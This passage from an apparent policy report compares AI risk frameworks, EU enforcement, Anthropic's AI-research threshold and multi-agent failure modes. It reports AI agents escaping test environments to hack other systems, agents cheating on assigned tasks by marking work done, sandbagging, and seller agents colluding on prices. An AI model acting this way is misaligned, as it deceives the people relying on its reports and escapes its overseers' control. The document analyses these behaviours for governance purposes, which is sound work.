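where *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's result on a general index of capability, and *w* is the weight that the user chooses, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, while a weak one has 60 and 20. With a weight of 0 the strong model looks safer, at 80 to 60. With a weight of 0.5 the scores are about 57 and 69, and the order reverses. Neither ranking is wrong. The first is about how a model behaves, and the second also allows for how much it could do if it behaved badly.

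That difference limits how far the dashboard can help with the Code. Developers must define the tiers for the four specified risks by capabilities, but the safety score mostly records behavior, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request. The capability figure comes from a general index and doesn't show whether a model could help build a biological weapon. A developer would still need specialized tests to set its tiers.

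Manipulation has the lowest score of the four risks for seven of the nine developers in the dashboard's overview, which suggests that the industry does not have this risk well covered. But manipulation was also the hardest risk to test. A person who compared reworded items with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Some low scores may therefore come from items whose meaning had changed. The amount of evidence also varies by risk. Of about 12,000 answers that two AI judges both graded, 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control, although some other tests were scored by fixed rules instead of judges.

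Emmerson and colleagues say that the dashboard measures neither systemic risk as a whole nor compliance with the law, but users may not notice this. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did *not* represent.

The dashboard's four rows also show how other work adopts the categories of a legal list. Discrimination, privacy and interactions between AI systems have no row, so a reader comparing two developers learns nothing about those dangers from the dashboard, however much evidence exists. Because the code and data are public, other researchers could add the missing rows.

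### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had legal duties under these rules since August 2, 2025, but the Commission promised that for the first year it would work with those that had signed the Code and not penalise them for incomplete compliance. The Commission gained the power to impose fines on August 2, 2026. Models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years and can change the list of specified risks at each review.

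*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, an August 2026 article on the technology site The Next Web, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first large test may be close. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

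Among the specified risks, loss of control fits such incidents best if nobody told the agents to leave their test environments. Cyber offence is a less obvious match because its definition concerns large, sophisticated attacks and its main examples involve helping malicious people, whereas here the agent was the attacker.

The harder problem is that the incidents happened during testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code also has them assess risks during development, but it requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes. A company could argue that a model it is still testing has not reached that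 point.

If the exemption applies, the boundary between research and sale will matter more than the list of risks. Providers would have to assess loss of control for every model on the market, but an agent that escaped during a test could break into other people's computers before that duty took effect.

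## Company safety frameworks: adding and dropping risk categories

AI developers choose which dangers to test for where the law allows, and several publish their lists in voluntary *safety frameworks*. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, almost two years before the EU Code appeared. Companies revise these frameworks often, so readers can compare what a company tested before and after it added or dropped a category.

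### From a threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term *Tracked Category* for a danger that the company measures before every major release. For cybersecurity, the procedure has four steps:

1. OpenAI describes how a model could cause severe harm and sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the risk rises meaningfully. A model reaches the "High" threshold if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help.
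2. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using the best tools available. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, at which the model may have reached the threshold.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results. It decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower studies, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities.
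4. If the model has crossed it, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. It must also guard against the model's own misbehavior before using it on a large scale inside the company. The group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

A higher threshold, "Critical", covers threats with no precedent. OpenAI hasn't yet specified safeguards for that level, so it promises to halt further development of a model that reaches it.

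The language model behind the mail assistant would go through these steps, but theft through false invoices would not trigger any of them. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At $5,000 each, 20 million takeovers would cost $100 billion, which is still below that threshold.

### Three companies' lists

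The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's list is the oldest, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
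|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Tracked |
| AI that acts against its developer's wishes | Research only | Threshold | Early, exploratory approach |
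| Manipulation | Dropped | No threshold | Added |

"Research only" means OpenAI studies the danger and reviews it from time to time but doesn't have to measure it before each release. Companies may still address dangers for which they set no threshold. For risks that its scaling policy leaves out, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both downgraded the danger of a model copying itself and keeping itself running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for this ability with a "checkpoint", which leads to more tests but not automatically to stricter safeguards. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as one category. In April 2025 it split the category, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and moving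 self-replication to research because it thought its account of how the harm would happen was not mature enough. Every company that signs the EU Code, however, must assess loss of control.

### Why persuasion left one list and manipulation joined another

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: there is a believable path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
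- *Severe*: the harm meets the company's definition.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

Failing one criterion is enough to keep a danger off OpenAI's list, so dangers can be dropped for different reasons. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-made content. OpenAI had been publishing test results on persuasion, so a lack of tests can't have been the reason. Nuclear weapons are a clearer case of severe harm, but OpenAI moved them to research partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information.

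Fortune said in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's position was narrower, since it still banned using its products for political campaigning and lobbying and continued to investigate influence operations.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation. Like OpenAI, it limits its framework to severe harm, but it wrote that condition into the category, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company said the addition put its earlier research on manipulation into practice. OpenAI's old category covered persuasion more broadly, which made it easier to find examples that fell short of severe harm. A narrower category might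 have met the severity criterion, although slow damage to public debate would still have been hard to fit under the fifth criterion.

### Test results before and after

Developers publish test results in *system cards* or *model cards*, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI lists six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which it had published findings under its framework before revising it. The revised framework is dated April 15, 2025, and the card for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, came out the next day.

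| Category | GPT-4.5 card, February 2025 | o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Rated "medium", with tests | No rating and no tests under the framework |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Rated "medium", together with nuclear and radiological weapons | Below "High" |
| Cybersecurity | Rated "low" | Below "High" |
| Autonomy | Rated "low" | Replaced by AI self-improvement, below "High" |

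The persuasion tests in the earlier card included games in which GPT-4.5 tried to talk another model into giving it money or saying a code word. The later card has neither these tests nor the persuasion category. Some of the autonomy tests remained after the reorganisation. SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix real software faults, appears in both cards, first as evidence about autonomy and then about self-improvement.

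The one-day gap makes it likely that the revision is why the persuasion results disappeared. OpenAI may still have run the tests without publishing them, and it said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. The revision also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings for every category because, according to OpenAI, they had played no part in practice. A "medium" rating for persuasion had therefore not been triggering special safeguards. The public lost a series of measurements that would have revealed any rise in persuasiveness from one model to the next.

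Google DeepMind's reports changed in the opposite direction. Its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from before the revision, covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive behavior by the model. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company added harmful manipulation and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The new category explains less of the change here, because Gemini 3 Pro was a stronger model, the company already had a research programme on manipulation, and the EU Code had made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks two months before the revision. Google might have published such tests without changing its own list.

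The Code also limits the effect of OpenAI's decision. A developer that follows the Code has to assess manipulation for models sold in the EU, even if its own framework doesn't track that risk.

### One threshold and several readings

A company can keep a category but change what it covers by rewording it. Anthropic has had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research since October 2024, because rapid progress could create new dangers faster than the company can find and deal with them. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it sees the rate of AI progress double, which it calls a "dramatic acceleration", and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research.

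In February 2026 Anthropic described this as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that the phrase could refer to AI abilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant AI abilities. The difference is large. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

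In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) offers a simple model of what that requires. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Because new algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers' work, she assumes that the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. If researchers worked twice as fast, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. Algorithms account for half of the progress in Anthropic's example, so overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the overall rate without faster growth in computing power would require algorithms to improve three times as fast and researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra's own estimate of the speed-up needed from researchers is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten after some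 months, as the easier discoveries run out.

In July 2026 Anthropic settled another ambiguity by deciding that a doubling of progress from AI tools, compared with progress without them, would not count if something else had slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate level. The trend might then continue without accelerating.

| Situation | Does it cross the July 2026 threshold? |
|---|---|
| AI doubles researchers' productivity, and overall progress rises by a fifth | No |
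| Progress is steady but would have halved without AI | No |
| Progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI | Yes |
| Progress hasn't doubled yet, but Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of AI | Yes |

The last row follows from the words "observe or expect" in the policy, and it turned out to matter within months.

### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

By February 2026 Anthropic found it hard to say that its models were below the threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that such judgements were more subjective than it would like. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

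*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next report, from August. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

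METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. It published a broader study of Anthropic the same day. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

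That range includes values on both sides of two, so a company that had to observe a doubling could have kept arguing that it had not. Anthropic had already said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's study that the company already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

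The word "expect" therefore brought the decision forward, as an early warning should. But outsiders have trouble checking an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The public has METR's conclusion but can't follow much of the reasoning behind it.

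Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than it once might have. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would have paused development under its first policy if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Its plans at this threshold include ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It can still choose to pause, and it commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

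OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement has a stronger consequence but is much harder to reach. One way to cross it is to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If development doubled in speed, a generation would take ten weeks, which would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of this part of OpenAI's. Two companies can therefore both list "AI that speeds up AI research" as a risk and respond to it at very different points.

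Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argues that companies should honor a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, because otherwise it isn't a commitment. Anthropic's July revision, which excluded one way of crossing the threshold, took effect a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. This looks like the kind of change Mowshowitz describes, but the company still declared the threshold met under the new wording four months later.

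### What capability thresholds leave out

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it, what it is connected to and how well its potential victims defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and, to a lesser degree, its tendencies, and cover its permissions and the setting in which people use it less systematically. They contrast this with older industries, which set limits on harm itself. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

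A threshold can trigger special safeguards for one model but not for a more dangerous one. Suppose the first model is just above the threshold, and its developer offers it only to a few vetted researchers. If one of them might attempt an attack once in 1,000 years, with a 10% chance of success, the expected rate is one successful attack in 10,000 years. The second model is just below the threshold and open to everyone. If people use it for 100 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, the expected rate is one successful attack in 100 years, which is 100 times as high.

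The mail assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its developer could raise the payment limit from $500 to $50,000, or sell the assistant to 10,000 more firms, without making the language model any more capable.

Ziosi and colleagues' criticism applies more to OpenAI's triggers than to its safeguards. Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI considers how an attacker could reach it, and possible safeguards include limiting access to trusted users and restricting what the model's surrounding software lets it do. OpenAI also reapplies its framework if a change in deployment, such as letting users retrain the model, could plausibly take the model over a threshold. But access and permissions affect the assessment mainly when they change what the model is capable of. There is no separate trigger for a change that multiplies the number of victims without making the model more capable.

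The choice of baseline also affects the result. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each developer compares its new model with models already on the market, every step can look small while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI avoids this in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new weapons. OpenAI still allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without similar protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

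### The case for a short list

Developers have good reasons not to track every risk. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for tracking a risk so that the most severe ones get proportionate attention. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than cover every obligation it has.

Anthropic's first year under its policy supports the argument that companies can test more thoroughly when they have fewer categories. The policy originally required the company to repeat its evaluations every three months, and the company found that this forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It later admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts or reason step by step. A team that had trouble testing a few categories properly would probably have done worse with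 20, unless the company had hired more people.

Even a short list of measurable dangers doesn't always tell staff in advance which results will trigger which safeguards, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows. Anthropic itself says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 revision, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the system cards.

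Listing only measurable dangers can also work against safety if a company applies the rule strictly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so the rule could remove this danger from the list just as it became more serious. OpenAI's research categories are a reasonable answer, because a danger can remain a named category with some funding while researchers look for a test. OpenAI did not make persuasion a research category, although it already knew how to test for it.

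A company could also keep the short list for its most demanding assessments and publish simpler measurements of other dangers. OpenAI's persuasion games needed no human volunteers, and repeating them for each model would have taken far less work than a study of biological weapons. If a company published both kinds of results, readers might assume that it had assessed every danger equally well, and the experiments with fault trees make this risk plausible. Stating how thoroughly each danger was assessed would reduce the risk.

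### Cheating on tasks

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

If a manager told the mail assistant to clear all unpaid bills by Friday, it could cheat by marking them as paid. The firm would lose a little money and some suppliers' goodwill, far less than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. None of the three lists in the table has a category for this. OpenAI's research category "sandbagging" is close, but it covers models that behave differently in tests than in real use, and an agent can cheat in both.

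Cheating can still count as evidence within another category. Once models reach its threshold for misaligned AI, Anthropic recommends that developers show, among other things, that the models don't tend to deceive or sabotage users. OpenAI accepts evidence that a model shows few signs of deception as part of the argument that it is safe to deploy. But the same critique notes that, in OpenAI's table of Tracked Categories, only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, so an agent that cheats in most of its runs but is poor at hacking would not trigger them.

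A developer could give cheating its own trigger, for instance by requiring closer monitoring of any agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs. By Gray Swan's figures, both Gemini models would meet this trigger and Fable 5.2 would narrowly miss it. The rate depends heavily on which 25 scenarios the testers chose, so the developer would have to set the scenarios as well as the percentage, and replace the scenarios before models learned to recognise them.

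## Risks between AI systems, and risks that build up slowly

A cheating rate, like a capability threshold, describes one AI system at a time. It doesn't measure risks from interactions between systems, or harms that build up over years without a reportable incident.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists interaction risks in detail, and MIT's researchers used that list to describe their multi-agent category. The paper excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. It therefore leaves out hidden text that hijacks one mail assistant, but covers a message that each hijacked assistant forwards to the next.

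### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. This is broader than the everyday meaning and includes overfishing a shared lake.
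- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one language model on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Their evidence for conflict comes from a simulation in which groups of agents shared fish, pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. For collusion, they cite real petrol prices in Germany. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 9% in markets with competition and by 28% where only two stations competed. The larger rise where there were fewer rivals suggests collusion, though higher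 margins don't prove it.

A separate list of seven *risk factors* describes how such failures come about.

| Risk factor | How it leads to failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent exploits something that another doesn't know | A trading program that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Errors or attacks spread from agent to agent | News articles that became less accurate each time a model rewrote them |
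| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable traits | Simulated generations of agents, in which some models cooperated much less than others |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions | The 2010 "flash crash", in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can withdraw | A Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
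| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | No case with advanced AI |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine several agents, or attack the links between them | Two models that together wrote code with security holes in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either alone |

The evidence is uneven. Later studies concluded that trading programs made the flash crash worse but didn't cause it. The Soviet system involved no modern AI, and Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative. The factors also overlap, and the flash crash counts as an example of two of them.

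### What a test of one model can't show

Each driving model followed a rule that works in its own country, so an examiner who tested them separately could pass both and miss the fault, which comes from combining them.

A model answered about 96% of factual questions correctly when it read the original news articles, but fewer than 60% when it read versions that had been rewritten eight times. The average loss was about five percentage points per rewrite, small enough that someone testing a single rewrite might well accept it.

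In the security example, the stronger model could write the code but refused harmful requests, while the weaker one complied but lacked the skill. An attacker could give each model the part of the task it was able and willing to do. The stronger model would look safe in a test of refusals, and the weaker one would look safe in a test of ability.

Limits that several agents share can also fail this way. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing groups of agents inside a company, describes service agents that can each grant a customer compensation. Suppose each agent may grant $100 and the company allows a total of $250 per customer. If three agents grant $100 each, they all obey their own limits, but the company pays $50 too much. The customer is satisfied, so a test that checks only whether the agents completed the task misses the violation. *EAIR* therefore records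 separately whether the task succeeded and whether the shared rule held. It classifies a violation as an interaction failure only if there is evidence in the agents' messages and actions that their interaction contributed to it.

### Two agents that correct the same error

The mail assistant and the supplier's agent can turn a small mistake into a large one even if both are honest and nobody attacks them. Suppose the firm has overpaid the supplier by $100. Both agents read the same bank statement each morning, and both are instructed to correct any difference and add 20% for bank charges and interest.

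If only the assistant acts, it deducts $120 from the next payment. The firm has now underpaid by $20, so the next day the assistant pays $24 more. The error shrinks to a fifth of its size each day. The supplier's agent corrects the error equally well when it acts alone.

When both act, the assistant deducts $120 and the supplier's agent refunds $120. The overpayment of $100 becomes an underpayment of $140. The next morning the assistant pays an extra $168, and the supplier's agent adds $168 to an invoice that the assistant pays automatically. The firm has now overpaid by $196.

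| Day | Error if one agent corrects | Error if both correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 overpaid | $100 overpaid |
| 1 | $20 underpaid | $140 underpaid |
| 2 | $4 overpaid | $196 overpaid |
| 3 | $0.80 underpaid | $274 underpaid |
| 10 | Less than a cent | $2,893 overpaid |

If each agent corrects *k* times the error, one agent multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, and two agents multiply it by 1 − 2*k*. Here *k* is 1.2, so the factors are −0.2 and −1.4. For any *k* between 1 and 2, the error shrinks with one agent and grows with two. More tests of the assistant against a passive supplier would only confirm that it works in that setting. The firm needs either a test partner that also makes corrections or an agreement that only one side will make them.

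Something similar has happened with much simpler programs. Hammond and colleagues mention two Amazon pricing bots that kept reacting to each other's prices in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

### Experiments with groups of agents

To show that interaction causes a failure, researchers need to compare a group with a similar case that lacks the interaction. *CooperBench* (2026) does this for programming by comparing two agents that each add one feature to the same software with a single agent that adds both. Pairs succeeded less often than single agents for every model tested, and success fell further as the number of agents grew. Letting the agents talk to each other didn't help. Because the workload is the same in both conditions, a lack of programming skill can't explain the gap. These results are from January 2026, and newer models may coordinate better.

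Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 group risks in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They kept the agents' roles and goals fixed and varied conditions such as who could talk to whom or which agent appeared to have authority. Seller agents drifted toward high prices without any channel for making a deal, and warnings against collusion often failed to stop them. In group decisions, a majority could win over a moderator who initially opposed its view, even when an expert in the minority disagreed.

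One of their results applies to the mail assistant's firm, which never settled who approves payments. Agents did well when their roles were very clear, because they followed instructions, and when their roles were very vague, because they adapted. They did worst in between, when their attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they had, so a partly written approval rule could be worse for the firm than no rule at all.

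Huang and colleagues report that such failures were frequent in their simulations. But they designed the simulations to make these failures possible, so the rates don't show how often the failures occur in companies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found little data on real failures, partly because organisations fear for their reputations.

### A second list, built from scenarios

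In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, listed risks to large parts of society. They began with an existing classification of *emergent behavior*, meaning behavior of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its parts alone. They kept the types that involve feedback between the parts and the whole, and found three risks in examples of these. A literature review added six. They then imagined AI agents running an electricity grid and a welfare system, and found four more risks in each scenario.

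They grouped the 17 risks into seven categories. These include risks from the start of a system's life, risks from the state it settles into, and "exit risks", in which agents lose trust and leave. Hammond and colleagues have no category for exit, and they divide risks by goals, which doesn't prompt anyone to ask how a system changes over time.

The method also leaves gaps, and Darius and colleagues say their list is not comprehensive. Nearly half of the risks come from two imagined cases, so a hospital scenario might have produced different ones. Some of their categories describe when a risk appears and others describe what the agents do or share, so one risk can fit more than one category. The correction loop fits under "observation sensitivity", because the agents react too strongly to new information, and also under "lack of system-level safety", which covers any harm from a system made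 of safe agents. Hammond and colleagues would call it miscoordination caused by destabilising dynamics. A firm that merged the two lists could therefore end up with four entries for the same loop.

### Too many combinations to test

Ten categories form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If a team took two days to assess each combination, the pairs would take 90 working days and the groups of three another 240. Fraunhofer's list of 17 risks would give 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. Assessors therefore need a quick way to choose which combinations to study.

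A *cross-impact matrix*, which forecasters have used since the 1960s, is one such tool. The team lists the same risks down the side and across the top, then scores each cell from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly) for how much the risk in the row would increase the risk in the column. The scores below are invented.

| Effect of the row on the column | Hidden instructions | Wrong payment | Correction loop | Staff stop checking | Total |
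|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | – | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong payment | 0 | – | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Correction loop | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Staff stop checking | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 14 |

Three of the six pairs contain a score of 3, so the team would study those first. "Staff stop checking" has the highest total on the right. It loses no money by itself and might rank last in an ordinary register, but here it makes every other risk worse. The matrix also shows chains of risks. For example, hidden instructions start correction loops only indirectly, by causing wrong payments.

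Ten categories need 90 scores, which a team could produce in a day or two. The scores are judgements, subject to the biases that the fault tree experiments measured, so it helps if several people fill in the matrix separately and then discuss the cells where their scores differ.

A matrix of pairs can also miss a danger that arises only when three things combine. The correction loop needs an error, an assistant that corrects it and a supplier's agent that also corrects it. Either agent alone would soon fix the error, and without an error the two agents have nothing to correct. If the team had entered these three things separately, it could have given every pair a 0. After screening the pairs, a team should therefore still check which safeguards act on the same thing at the same time.

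### Harm without a single event or culprit

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

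Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use this case to criticize the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, whether that is the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. They propose adding a *structural* perspective, which means also examining how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. They argue that in many situations, changing one person's behavior would leave the risk almost the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

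Other writers have objected that a third category would be hard to separate from the first two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that one could reserve the term for risks where structural causes are especially important, but that the boundary would be vague. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says "structural" suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. A company could therefore use the label to avoid responsibility. The Uber crash would also fit under both "accident" and "structural", so assessors could count it twice. Assessors would largely avoid these problems if they treated structure as a further question about every scenario, which is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed.

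The second difficulty is that some risks build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The catastrophe could come from a sudden, overwhelming event (a *decisive* risk) or from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, that gradually add up until they cross a critical threshold (an *accumulative* risk).

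The same pattern can occur on a much smaller scale. Suppose a false invoice costs a fraudster $100 to prepare and brings in $1,000 if a firm pays it. Firms catch 95% of these invoices, so the average attempt brings in $50 and the fraudster loses money. As mail assistants prove reliable, thousands of firms check a little less each year, and the share they catch falls to 93%, 91% and then 89%. In the third year, the average attempt brings in $110, which makes fraud profitable, and the number of attempts could jump.

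If a firm's alarm goes off only when detection falls by four points in a year, it would never go off, because detection falls by two points each year. If the firm compared each year with the first, the alarm would go off in the second year, before fraud became profitable. But a single firm that restored its checks would mainly protect itself, because fraudsters who can't tell firms apart respond to the average detection rate across firms. Readers of the incident reports would learn which fraudsters were to blame for each theft, but not why fraud rose sharply that year.

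Darius and colleagues describe a slower case in their welfare scenario. One agency's AI wrongly labels a family "high-risk", and other agencies' agents copy the label. The family faces more checks and stops applying for help. The system treats the fall in applications as a fall in need, and the budget shrinks. The scenario is imaginary, but it draws on real scandals with automated welfare decisions in the Netherlands and Australia.

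Lists built around events and actors don't easily accommodate a gradual process like this. The MIT repository, for example, gives each risk a single code for entity, intent and timing. But in the welfare case, many people and systems each contributed a little over several years, most of them following their instructions, and no single date could be entered in an incident report. An assessor could still list "loss of trust in public services", but would struggle to define a scenario and assign it a probability.

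### Who could assess a diffuse risk?

Developers can reasonably reply that such risks are too diffuse to assess for each model. The company that trained the mail assistant's language model can't calculate its share of a decline in checking across thousands of firms, because other models, staff cuts and good experience with automation all contribute. Developers might all count the same harm if each had to estimate the whole effect, but they might all find the harm negligible if each estimated only its own share. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say that the effects of technological change are very hard to predict.

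This is a good argument against asking each developer for a probability, but not against assessing the risk. Somebody has to examine a larger unit than a single developer, as with several reactors on one site. A financial regulator could measure the share of false invoices that firms catch and compare it with the share in a fixed starting year. It would need data from many firms, including the false invoices they discovered only after paying. Developers could supply what they know, such as how often customers let an assistant pay without approval.

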